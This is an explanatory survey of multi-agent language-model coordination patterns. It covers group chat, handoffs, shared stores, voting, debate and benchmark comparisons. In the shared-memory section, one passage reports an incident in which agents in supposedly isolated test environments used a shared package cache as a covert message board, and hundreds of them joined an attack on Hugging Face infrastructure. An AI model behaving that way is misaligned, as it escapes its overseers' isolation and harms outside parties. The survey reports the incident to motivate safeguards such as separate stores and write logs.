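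1. A manager chooses the next speaker.
2. The manager asks that agent for a message. To produce it, the agent may call a model, run code or consult a person.
3. The manager broadcasts the message to all the other agents, which add it to their histories.
4. The software checks whether to stop, for example because an agent has written "TERMINATE" or the chat has reached its maximum length. If not, the loop starts again.

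In the newspaper example, once the footnote about the new counting method came up in the chat, the manager could bring the finder back to look for figures counted the old way, even if the developer hadn't planned for that step.

The manager controls every turn, although the transcript may look like a meeting of equals. No agent can interrupt or reply until the manager selects it. Microsoft describes the current version of the pattern as a star, with an orchestrator in the middle. Information still flows as widely as if every agent could message every other. The manager can also be much simpler than one that plans and delegates, since it only has to choose the next speaker.

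AutoGen still receives fixes but no new features, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. Microsoft (2026) calls its Agent Framework the successor to AutoGen and to Semantic Kernel, an older Microsoft toolkit. Group chats and handoffs have been stable in both of the framework's programming languages since July, according to Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026).

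### Choosing the next speaker

In a round-robin chat, the agents speak in the same order every round. This needs no extra model calls and makes a run easy to follow, but agents get a turn even when they have nothing to add.

A rule can be more selective about who speaks next. In one of Microsoft's examples, a researcher agent keeps speaking until it writes "I have finished", and then the writer agent speaks. The rule takes little compute and is easy to check, but it fails if the researcher writes "My research is complete" instead.

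Wu and colleagues added a third agent to a system playing the text-based household game on which Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion. A rule had this agent speak at the start and whenever the main agent had proposed the same action three times in a row. It supplied general facts, such as the need to pick up an object before examining it. With GPT-3.5, average success rose from 54 to 69 per cent. But Wu's team wrote these facts after studying failed attempts, so a single agent with the same facts in its prompt might have done as well.

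A model can also choose the speaker, based on the conversation and a description of each agent. This can handle situations that no rule covers, but it adds a model call to every turn, and the model may name several agents or none. AG2, an independent continuation of AutoGen, lets developers set how many times to retry the selection in those cases.

Wu and colleagues compared two prompts for the model that chose the speaker. One framed the choice as a role-play, and the other listed the roles, the history and the next speaker's task. They wrote 12 test tasks, such as working out the profit from buying 200 Apple shares at the month's lowest price and selling them at its highest. They also tested a simpler two-agent system.

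| System | Solved, GPT-3.5 | Calls per task | Solved, GPT-4 | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 8 | 9.9 | 9 | 6.8 |
| Group chat, role-play prompt | 9 | 5.3 | 11 | 4.5 |
| Group chat, task-based prompt | 7 | 4.0 | 8 | 4.0 |

The AutoGen paper concluded that choosing speakers with a role-play prompt led to more successes and fewer model calls than using a task-based prompt. Its table shows that the role-play prompt succeeded on only two or three more tasks and used more calls. The experiment didn't include a group chat with fixed turns, so it can't show whether choosing speakers with a model is worth the extra calls.

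### Knowing when to stop

The two-agent system often had trouble ending a chat. With GPT-3.5, it solved eight of the 12 tasks but failed to terminate properly on nine, including at least five that it solved.

Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, let chats run for up to 10,000 iterations. A script alternated between a designer and a programmer, who had to write a game about Fibonacci numbers. The researchers tried 12 pairings of older open models. Four pairs produced a correct program at the start, but three of them moved away from it after 3, 21 and 69 iterations and never returned to it. The other eight never produced a correct program. Most pairs ended up repeating themselves, and one exchanged goodbyes in its last few turns.

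This was one open-ended task, and current models may stay on topic longer. Still, if the script had run the program after every turn and stopped at the first correct version, it would have kept the three solutions that were lost and avoided thousands of turns.

A stopping rule also has to test for the right condition. In another of Microsoft's examples, the chat ends when the reviewer's message contains the word "approve", so it would also end if the reviewer wrote "I can't approve this yet". A separate yes-or-no field for approval would avoid the problem.

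### The cost of reading the conversation

Suppose each turn adds $m$ tokens to a chat. The speaker in turn $t$ reads the $t-1$ messages before it, so over $T$ turns the agents read

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-1)\,m = \frac{mT(T-1)}{2}$$

tokens of history. With $T = 20$ and $m = 300$, that is 57,000 tokens. If each agent read only the last message, the total would be 5,700. Both figures leave out the task and the agents' instructions.

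The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula because only the speaker makes a model call. Broadcasting a message to silent agents uses no model tokens until they speak. But larger groups usually need more turns. If every agent has to speak five times, going from four agents to eight doubles the turns to 40 and raises the history read to 234,000 tokens. If a model chooses each speaker, it has to read the history too, which doubles the total. Choosing speakers in a fixed order or by simple rules avoids this extra reading.

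Summaries can shorten the history, but writing them also uses tokens. If each speaker reads a 500-token summary and the last message, the total is about 15,200 tokens over 20 turns. Rewriting the summary after every turn means reading about the same number of tokens again and writing 9,500. If written tokens cost five times as much as read ones, this costs more than giving every speaker the full history. Summarising every five or ten turns makes more sense, although each summary can still drop a detail such as the footnote.

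Selective visibility hides some messages from some agents. In Wu and colleagues' chess game, a board agent checks each move and sends illegal ones back to the player. The opponent doesn't see this exchange and doesn't need to. In other tasks, it's harder to know in advance which agents will need which messages, and agents can't correct mistakes in messages they don't receive.

Caching reduces the cost of processing the history without changing it. Agents with different instructions share little cached text, but each can reuse its own earlier prompt. If three agents take turns in the 20-turn chat, about 16,200 of the 57,000 tokens are new to the agent that reads them, and the cache can cover the rest. However, the full history still takes up space in the context window and may distract the agents. Replacing old messages with a summary invalidates the cache from the summary onward.

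Group chat is adaptable but takes a lot of compute when conversations get long. A single ordered transcript makes it fairly easy to find where an error first appeared, but it is harder to tell whether later speakers checked the error or just went along with it. Debate has the same problem.

### Passing control without a manager

Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) uses an online shop to explain how handoffs work. The developer declares which transfers are possible, and the framework turns each one into a tool that the sending agent can call. A triage agent can pass a customer to the orders agent or the returns agent, and these two can pass the customer to each other or back to triage. The returns agent can also pass a suspicious case to a fraud agent, which can't pass it on.

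Each tool has a description, such as "Suspected return fraud or abuse", which the model reads when deciding whether to use it. When an agent finishes a turn without calling a handoff tool, the system waits for the customer's next message. Depending on the settings, that message goes to triage or to the agent that spoke last.

An agent that receives a handoff takes over the whole task, rather than reporting back to an orchestrator as a worker does. It can ask the customer a question and handle the answer without going through a manager. The agents decide where to route the task, but only along the paths in the developer's graph.

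The same freedom allows agents to pass a case back and forth in a loop. If a customer wants to exchange a jacket for a larger one, the returns agent may treat this as a new order and hand it to the orders agent, which hands it back because the old jacket has to be returned first. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but the exchange makes no progress, and every transfer adds a model call that processes the conversation again.

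Fewer permitted transfers mean fewer possible loops. The shop's graph permits seven transfers. In the Python version, if the developer declares none, every agent can hand over to every other, which allows 12 transfers among four agents. Microsoft also offers an experimental mode in which agents continue without waiting for the user, with a limit on each agent's turns so that the workflow can't run indefinitely. A developer could also count the transfers and send the case to a person after, say, the fourth.

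Context can also get lost in a handoff. Microsoft's framework shares only user and agent messages, not the contents of tool calls, although Microsoft states that the receiving agent has the full context of what has happened so far. In one of Microsoft's examples, an order agent can look up an order's status, while a refund agent can only issue refunds. If the order agent finds that the parcel hasn't shipped but writes only "I'll connect you with refunds", the refund agent can neither see the status nor look it up.

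Other platforms share less context by default. In Kore.ai's software, developers have to pass it explicitly, according to the company's documentation, *Multi-Agent Orchestration*. That keeps prompts shorter, but developers have to anticipate what the next agent will need.

Handoffs avoid a manager's calls and most calls to specialists that a task doesn't need. A log of the transfers shows which agent had control at each point, so a developer can spot a loop quickly. A missing tool result is harder to find, because the receiving agent's answer may look sensible given the messages it was given.

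### Blackboards and message buses

In a blackboard system, specialists watch a common store and contribute when they can add to its contents. The idea is much older than language models. Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system described in 1980, combined the work of specialised programs this way. Linda, a programming model from 1985, let separate processes coordinate through a shared memory.

With language models, the store can be a database, a set of files or a single document. Anthropic gives the example of four agents that research one question through academic papers, industry reports, patents and news. If the agent reading papers finds an important researcher, the agent reading industry reports can immediately look into that researcher's company. The agents don't have to wait for a turn or for an orchestrator to pass on the discovery, and the others can continue if one stops.

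Agents using a shared store can read less than in a group chat because they can open only the entries they need. But an agent has to know that an entry exists, and looking takes a model call. Two agents may also keep triggering each other, with one writing a finding, the other a follow-up, and the first a response to that. Anthropic calls these reactive loops and recommends a time limit, a stop after several rounds without new findings, or an agent dedicated to deciding when the store contains a good enough answer.

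A message bus delivers events to agents, so they don't have to look for entries in a shared store. In Anthropic's example, a triage agent publishes security alerts under topics such as network attacks or stolen credentials, and a router delivers each one to the agents that subscribe to its topic. A developer can add an agent for a new kind of threat without changing the others. MetaGPT's document pool combines event delivery with a shared store.

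The bus makes a system easy to extend but hard to debug. If the router misclassifies or drops an alert, no agent handles it and nothing crashes. One alert can also trigger a chain of events across several agents. To reconstruct what happened, a developer needs logs that link each event to the one that caused it.

### Claiming tasks and merging edits

Agents that share a workspace need a way to avoid doing the same job twice. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested a system in which one agent writes the outline of a program with gaps marked "TODO", and up to five others fill the gaps. To claim a gap, an agent writes its name beside it, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If its name is still there, the agent starts work. If two agents write at nearly the same time, a fixed rule keeps one name and the other agent looks for another gap.

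Pugachev's proof that two agents can never claim the same gap assumes that all copies of the document agree by the second reading. The 50-millisecond wait before that reading could be too short, because the reported median delay for updates is also 50 milliseconds and the slowest 5 per cent take 200 or more.

Agents sharing a workspace may edit the same document at once. With ordinary storage, one agent's write may erase another's. Developers can prevent this by locking the part being edited, rejecting a write if that part has changed since the agent read it, or assigning each agent a separate part. CodeCRDT instead uses conflict-free replicated data types, which merge simultaneous edits by fixed rules so that every copy ends up identical.

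Pugachev ran 600 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeating each of six small web-programming tasks 50 times with agents working in sequence and 50 times with agents working in parallel.

| Task | Sequential | Parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21% | −11% |
| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7% | +10% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7% | −12% |
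| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +36% | +82% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29% | +98% |
| Algorithm visualizer | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39% | +189% |

Working in parallel made three tasks faster and three slower, and the average time rose by 13.1 per cent. Pugachev attributes the slowdowns to the extra code the parallel agents wrote, since they took less time per character on five of the six tasks. But users still have to wait for the whole program. The extra code may itself result from poor coordination, if agents wrote overlapping functions because they couldn't see one another's unfinished work.

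The longer programs did not clearly do more for the user either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also the grader, scored the parallel programs 25 per cent higher on performance and 7.7 per cent lower on code quality. The overall score rose by only 1 per cent, and no humans checked these ratings.

The three faster tasks were those whose parts Pugachev classed as mostly independent, which fits the usual advice about parallel work. However, Pugachev made that classification after the runs, and later calls the Markdown editor highly interdependent when explaining why it took more time per character. The experiment also compares two ways of using the same workspace, so it does not show whether an orchestrator would have done better.

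Every merge succeeded, but a merged program can still define the same variable twice or connect parts that don't fit. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and reports a rate of about 5 to 10 per cent for such conflicts, but also rates of 20 per cent for simple tasks and 80 per cent for complex ones. These figures can't all measure the same thing, so the true rate is unclear.

### Agents that share a memory without knowing it

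Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested whether agents use a shared store when no prompt mentions other agents. In each run, four agents shared a store that each agent's prompt described as a place for its own intermediate results. Two agents each had half of one problem. In one run, the first could work out that C_B was 34 and the second that C_A was 39, but each had to submit the product, 1,326. The other two agents had unrelated problems they could solve alone.

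One researcher built the original system, and another in the same group rebuilt it from a written protocol without seeing the original code. They fixed the design of the main comparisons before collecting the data. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Astra in 50 runs per condition, with the original system first and the rebuilt one second.

| Store | Prompt included "check your workspace again before submitting" | Runs in which an agent read another's entry | Runs in which both halves led to the right answer |
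|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| Shared | No | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Private | Yes | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Private | No | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The private store looked the same to the agents as the shared one, so the sharing must explain the successes. The sentence about checking again had a more surprising effect. Every agent with half of the problem looked at the store at the start, when it was empty. Without that sentence, the agents wrote less often, and none of them listed the store's contents again after their partner had written something.

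Other models failed because their agents had nothing to find in the store. Claude Sonnet 5 agents seldom wrote their intermediate results there, and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents almost never did. When the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, both models found and used them in at least 48 of 50 runs. Developers who want agents to cooperate through a store should therefore tell them to record partial results and to check the store again later.

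The agents were probably keeping notes for themselves rather than trying to communicate, since GPT-6 Astra agents wrote to the private store about as often as to the shared one. The task also made cooperation unusually easy, because it named the missing value and the agents used the same name in the store. All four agents in a run used the same model, and the arithmetic was simple.

Sharing can also lead agents to overwrite each other's work by accident. In the same run, the two agents with unrelated problems both saved their answers as "eighth_term", and the second answer, 77, replaced the first, 52. The first agent then read 77, recognised that it was wrong and submitted 52 instead. With a harder problem, it might not have noticed the error.

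Such channels can appear where no developer intended them. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in July 2026. Agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments had turned a shared cache of software packages into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

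Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separate stores for agents that shouldn't share data, separate sets of names for those that should, and a log of who wrote each entry. In their experiment, stored values didn't include the writer's identity, so an agent that read the value 77 couldn't tell that another agent had written it. The log also makes errors easier to trace.

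## Independent answers, voting and debate

Several agents can answer the same question independently, and a program then picks the most common answer. This is simpler than a group chat or a shared workspace, where agents influence one another throughout a task.

### When a vote is more accurate than the voters

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three agents are right or if exactly two are:

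$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

If five independent agents are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 83.7 per cent of the time. Voting can also lower accuracy: if three agents are each right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any single wrong one. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that if each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any single wrong one, accuracy approaches 100 per cent as independent agents are added, even if each agent is usually wrong.

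The gain disappears if the agents all make the same errors. If three agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and always agree, their vote is also right 70 per cent of the time. If they always agree on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, the vote is right 74.2 per cent of the time. In the newspaper example, three agents that all overlook the footnote will all answer 11.8 per cent, and counting their answers can't reveal the error.

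Different models may share fewer errors because their developers trained them differently, and different prompts may lead one model to try different methods. But models from different companies still make many of the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between more accurate models, so the problem may persist as models improve.

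On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models of varying strength scored 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Adding weaker voters is a poor substitute for using a better model, though voting can still be useful when a developer doesn't know in advance which model is best.

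Voting also requires answers that a program can match. If three agents describe the rise in ridership as "11.8 per cent", "about 12 per cent" and "5.9 million journeys", a program that simply compares text will count three different answers. Requiring a set format solves this for numbers and multiple-choice questions, but not for summaries or biographies, which can differ in every sentence and still be equally good.

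### Debate, round by round

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the version of debate that most later studies test:

1. Each agent answers the question separately.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasoning, then writes an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a set number of rounds.
4. If they still disagree, a vote decides.

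In one example of multi-agent debate, two agents must find the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guesses a total of 225. The other calculates 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading this solution, the first agent corrects the number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. In the third round, it accepts 595.

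With three copies of GPT-3.5, the results were:

| Method | Arithmetic | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Vote among three answers | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Each test had only 100 problems, so debate's four-point advantage over voting in grade-school maths could be due to chance. Debate also used more model calls than voting. Still, Du and colleagues found cases in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one, which voting can't do. In other cases, the agents confidently agreed on a wrong answer.

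### Mixture-of-agents

If a program can't match the answers, another model can combine them. In a mixture-of-agents, several models called proposers answer separately, and an aggregator reads their answers and writes a new one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranges the models in layers, with each model reading all the answers from the layer before. If every layer uses the same models, this is close to a debate in which only one agent speaks in the last round.

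Six open models arranged in three layers scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5 per cent for GPT-4o. The benchmark uses a GPT-4 model to compare each answer with a reference answer, so the score measures that model's preferences more than factual accuracy.

Wang and colleagues attributed part of the gain to using different models. In a two-layer version, six different proposers scored 61.3 per cent, while six samples from one model scored 56.7. But *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported 65.7 per cent for six samples from WizardLM, the strongest of the six models, and 59.1 for the original mixture. The results probably differ because the two papers used different single models. Wang and colleagues' 56.7 matches their result with Qwen1.5-110B as the proposer. With WizardLM as the proposer, they got 63.8, which is higher than the mixture's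 61.3.

The aggregator can also make answers worse. Li and colleagues had a general model combine six answers from a specialised maths model. This scored 68.4 per cent, better than any of the 13 mixtures they tried but slightly below the 69.6 per cent the maths model scored alone.

### Conformity

An agent in a debate may abandon a correct answer because most of the others disagree. Counting changed answers overstates this effect, because agents also change answers without influence from others. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. Where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

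Agents changed 37 per cent of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Of the answers they kept when alone, they switched 29.3 per cent to a peer's answer when they saw only what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 295 were from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

A correct minority had little influence. When the researchers controlled what four peers answered, agents were right 14.0 per cent of the time with one correct peer, 61.2 per cent with two and 89.2 per cent with three. Over all 4,900 questions, reading peers' reasoning did not improve the group's vote any more than reconsidering alone:

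| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote among five answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after reconsidering alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after reading peers' reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning turned 107 wrong group answers into right ones and 107 right ones into wrong ones.

Conformity also makes agreement a less reliable sign that an answer is correct. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B all gave the same wrong answer to 16.4 per cent of questions after a debate, compared with 2.4 per cent when they answered independently.

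Agents that give in to the majority may still hold the information behind their original answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of four models and found that agents that had given in still represented the intermediate fact their first answer relied on. Leaving an agent's own earlier answer out of the prompt raised the rate at which one small Qwen model gave in, from 8 to 89 per cent.

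### Choi and colleagues' case for voting

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of either Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged the results over the 14 model-benchmark pairs. A single run scored 0.670, a vote among five answers 0.747, and a two-round debate 0.715.

The five debaters start by answering separately, and the voting baseline counts those answers before any debater reads them. A developer could therefore get the vote's result by stopping the debate before the discussion starts. Sampling and voting alone add 0.076 over a single run, and the discussion then loses 0.031, which leaves debate with a net gain of 0.045.

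Debate was ahead on six of the 14 pairs, tied on one and behind on seven. Its gains were all below three points, while its largest loss, for Qwen on arithmetic, was 23 points. Leaving out that pair cuts the average loss by about half, to 1.6 points. The results are stronger evidence that debate adds little than that it usually does harm.

Choi and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for why discussion may not help. In their model, each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After reading a round of answers, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it.

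For example, suppose five agents each start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so each has a 70 per cent chance of being right. On average, 3.5 of the five answers in the next round will be right and 1.5 wrong. If each agent counts all five, including its own, its expected belief in the right answer becomes

$$\frac{7 + 3.5}{10 + 5} = 0.70.$$

A debate may push the agents towards the right answer or away from it, but the average across debates stays the same. Mathematicians call this a martingale. Voting can still become less accurate, because all five agents update on the same answers and so become more likely to make the same errors, which reduces the benefit of voting.

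The proof assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons behind them. Yet debate is supposed to let agents judge each other's reasoning, as when the first agent in the treasure problem could see that the other's calculation was better. The assumption seems roughly adequate for these two models, since the agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat over the rounds. It fits GPT-4o less well. On questions where Hao and colleagues' agents disagreed, individual accuracy was 42.2 per cent after agents reconsidered alone and 45.9 per cent after they read their peers' reasoning, although the group's vote did not improve.

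Choi and colleagues also tested an idealised debate in which an agent kept its answer once it was right. For Qwen, this raised average accuracy to about 0.83 after five rounds, compared with 0.77 for voting. Right answers therefore appeared during the debates, but the agents needed a way to recognise and keep them. When agents instead kept any answer that matched the majority, accuracy was higher than in ordinary debate but slightly lower than with voting.

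### Do mixed models help?

Defenders of debate argue that copies of one model are too similar to gain much from one another's answers. Du and colleagues paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 maths problems. ChatGPT solved 14 alone and Bard solved 11, and together they solved 17.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, with 80 teams of three different open models. Each team produced nine answers over three rounds of debate. For comparison, the same models gave nine independent answers and voted. Debate averaged 88.4 per cent and voting 89.4.

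Mixing models improved the discussion. Mixed teams overturned 63.7 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for single-model teams. But mixing also improved voting, which required no discussion. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) likewise found that mixed teams rarely debated better than the best single-model team.

Giving copies of one model different personalities worked less well. Ferreira and colleagues found that three almost identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on grade-school maths and 7.3 on common-sense questions, compared with debate without personas. Very different personas lowered accuracy less, so the loss seems to come from role-playing itself. The loss may be smaller with larger models.

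The same experiments uncovered a technical error that can make debate look worse than it is. When long transcripts filled the context window, some agents returned empty answers, which the program marked as wrong. In teams of identical models, debate at first scored 1.8 points lower than voting, but the difference almost vanished when the researchers repeated the affected runs with a larger window.

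Discussion also reduces the diversity that mixed models bring. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), groups of different models wrote creative answers. In one test, debate scored higher than voting on quality (85.6 versus 79.2) but lower on diversity (3.29 versus 3.41), a measure of how much the results vary between sessions. A second test showed the same pattern. A modified debate that gave each agent a different approach to the task raised diversity to 3.91 and kept most of the gain in quality. For brainstorming, standard debate can therefore produce better ideas but a narrower range of them.

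Most of these experiments used small models. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared five structures using Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 prediction-market questions. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two structures differed by a statistically significant amount, but 100 questions are too few to rule out modest effects.

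### Weighting answers by confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues added confidence weights to Choi and colleagues' model in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026). They proved that beliefs would drift towards the truth if agents gave more weight to confident answers and those answers were more often right. They then trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to report their confidence more accurately and to use other agents' confidence when revising. To start each debate with more varied answers, they sampled ten and kept the five with the most distinct conclusions.

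The combined method beat a five-answer vote on all eight test sets with both models, by about 2.4 points on average. This is the best result for debate among these studies, but the comparison favours debate because the debaters had extra training that rewarded correct answers and their starting answers came from a larger pool. A fairer baseline would be a vote among ten answers from the trained model. But training without the confidence reward gave lower scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, so confidence probably contributed.

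*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which weighting votes by calibrated confidence worked slightly better than counting them equally.

### Reading fewer answers

In a sparse debate, each agent reads only some of the others' answers. This saves tokens and might preserve disagreement for longer. If each of ten agents reads two peers' answers instead of all nine, the total number of answers read per round falls from 90 to 20.

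Limiting how many peers each agent reads doesn't necessarily prevent conformity. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that conformity was already high when agents in teams of ten small models read only two peers. In Choi and colleagues' two-round debates, sparse debate scored slightly lower than full debate with Qwen and slightly higher with Llama. With both models, it scored lower than voting.

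Choosing which answers to pass on seems more promising than passing on fewer. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) kept messages that disagreed with one another, and scored higher than a majority vote on some tests and lower on others. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) trained agents built on Qwen3 8B to choose whom to consult. On a test of common misconceptions, these agents gave up a correct minority answer 18.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.7 per cent in ordinary debate, and their accuracy was 80.8 per cent, compared with 68.8. These results don't establish an advantage over voting.

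### Errors that are easier to recognise than to avoid

Debate should help most when an agent that couldn't find the right answer can recognise it in someone else's work, and there is some evidence that this happens. Hao and colleagues studied agents that read their peers' reasoning, adjusting for how many peers supported each answer. Agents that had been wrong adopted a right answer about 40 per cent of the time when one was available, while agents that had been right adopted a wrong answer about 32 per cent of the time. But in about half of the cases where an agent kept a wrong answer after reconsidering alone, none of its peers had the right one.

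In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, too, agents corrected more answers (7.6 per cent) than they made wrong (4.0 per cent). Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In a test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 per cent before discussion to 87.2 per cent after one exchange and then stayed level. To be worth using, debate has to raise accuracy by more than a vote on the same answers would.

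Task difficulty may also matter, since Zhu and colleagues found larger gains from debate on harder test sets, where the agents' first answers varied more. In Choi and colleagues' experiments on grade-school maths, voting beat two-round debate by 5.3 points with Qwen and 8.0 with Llama, perhaps because models of that size are poor at checking one another's work even when solutions ought to be easy to check.

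*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that, on logic problems, agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97 per cent of the time, whichever model they used. When the majority was wrong, some models were much better than others at correcting the error.

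## Patterns compared on the same task

Researchers can compare patterns directly by running several of them on the same task with the same model. Task difficulty and model ability then can't explain differences in the results, although prompts and software still can.

### Extracting data from financial filings

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing* (Kulkarni and Kulkarni, 2026) compared four patterns on 10,000 company reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Each system had to extract 25 fields, such as net income, board size and the chief executive's pay.

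In the sequential version, agents worked in a fixed chain. In the parallel version, separate agents extracted financial, governance and pay data at the same time, and another agent merged the results. In the hierarchical version, a supervisor assigned the work and reassigned any field that a worker reported with low confidence. In the reflexive version, a verifier checked formats, totals and supporting passages, and sent errors back for up to three rounds of correction.

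They used five models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best:

| Pattern | F1 | Filings with every field right | Median time | Cost per filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.903 | 64.8% | 38.7 s | $0.187 |
| Parallel | 0.914 | 67.2% | 21.3 s | $0.221 |
| Hierarchical | 0.929 | 71.8% | 46.2 s | $0.261 |
| Reflexive | 0.943 | 75.8% | 74.1 s | $0.430 |

F1 combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of correct values that the system finds. The four patterns ranked in the same order with every model, but the choice of model mattered more than the pattern. The simple pipeline with Claude had a higher F1 than the reflexive system with either open model, Llama 3 70B (0.878) or Mixtral 8x22B (0.851).

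Most of the hierarchy's advantage came from second attempts. Without them, its F1 was 0.908, only 0.005 above the pipeline and slightly below the parallel system. A developer could probably get much of the benefit by adding a selective recheck to a pipeline.

Kulkarni and Kulkarni also report that the reflexive system fell from first place to last, with an F1 of 0.871, as the load on a fixed set of machines rose from 1,000 to 100,000 filings a day. The hierarchy fell to 0.891 and the parallel system, now the best, to 0.898. They attribute this to requests having to queue, so that time limits cut off the correction rounds. This is plausible, since a loop with a variable number of rounds is especially exposed to time limits. Even in the main test, the slowest 1 per cent of filings took the reflexive system more than 247 seconds, over three times its median.

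Kulkarni and Kulkarni present all the filings and runs as real and never mention simulation. But they provide no link to their data or code, and several of their figures are hard to reconcile:

- They examined 125 errors per pattern, so each error is 0.8 per cent of the total. Yet they attribute 28.4 per cent of the pipeline's errors to one cause, which would be 35.5 errors.
- At the prices they list, the pipeline's tokens would cost about $0.48 per filing instead of $0.187. The gap is similar for all four patterns, so an unmentioned discount could explain it without changing the relative costs.
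- They say that an optimised hierarchy achieves 89 per cent of the reflexive system's gain over the pipeline at 1.15 times the pipeline's cost. Their table shows about half the gain at 0.79 times the cost.
- The optimised hierarchy combines three ways of saving money but costs more than a version with only one of them ($0.148 versus $0.127).
- They don't explain how they simulated or sustained a load of 100,000 filings a day with a set of 10,000.

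The exact figures are weak evidence, though none of this proves that Kulkarni and Kulkarni invented or simulated any runs. The ranking is more believable, because extra checks usually cost more and can catch errors. The benchmark has no single-agent baseline, so it can't show whether any of the four patterns was worth using.

### Generating unit tests

Agha and Miqdad compared two patterns from their catalogue with a single agent. Each system had to write unit tests (short programs that check whether a function returns the right results) for 30 functions from TestEval, a benchmark built from practice problems on the website LeetCode. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4, and each system made three attempts at every function.

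The single agent wrote its tests in a single pass. The sequential system used a planner to list inputs and expected outputs, then a coder to turn the list into tests, and finally a tester. In the hierarchical system, a supervisor delegated work to an analyst and a writer. All three systems could retry up to three times after a failure.

| | Single agent | Sequential | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
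| Successful runs | 81.1% | 92.2% | 54.4% |
| Mean cost per task | $0.083 | $0.089 | $0.308 |
| Median time | 35 s | 42 s | 142 s |
| Median agent turns | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Problems with the same outcome in all three runs | 20 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The pipeline succeeded in ten more runs than the single agent for about half a cent more per task. Some of that gain could be chance, because there were only 30 different problems. But three of the pipeline's seven failures were caused by the model provider's limit on requests, which is unrelated to the pattern.

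Agha and Miqdad attribute the gain to planning. The planner worked out what the function should return before any tests were written, whereas the single agent often guessed wrong and had to repair its tests. They didn't try a single agent instructed to work out the expected results first, which might have done as well.

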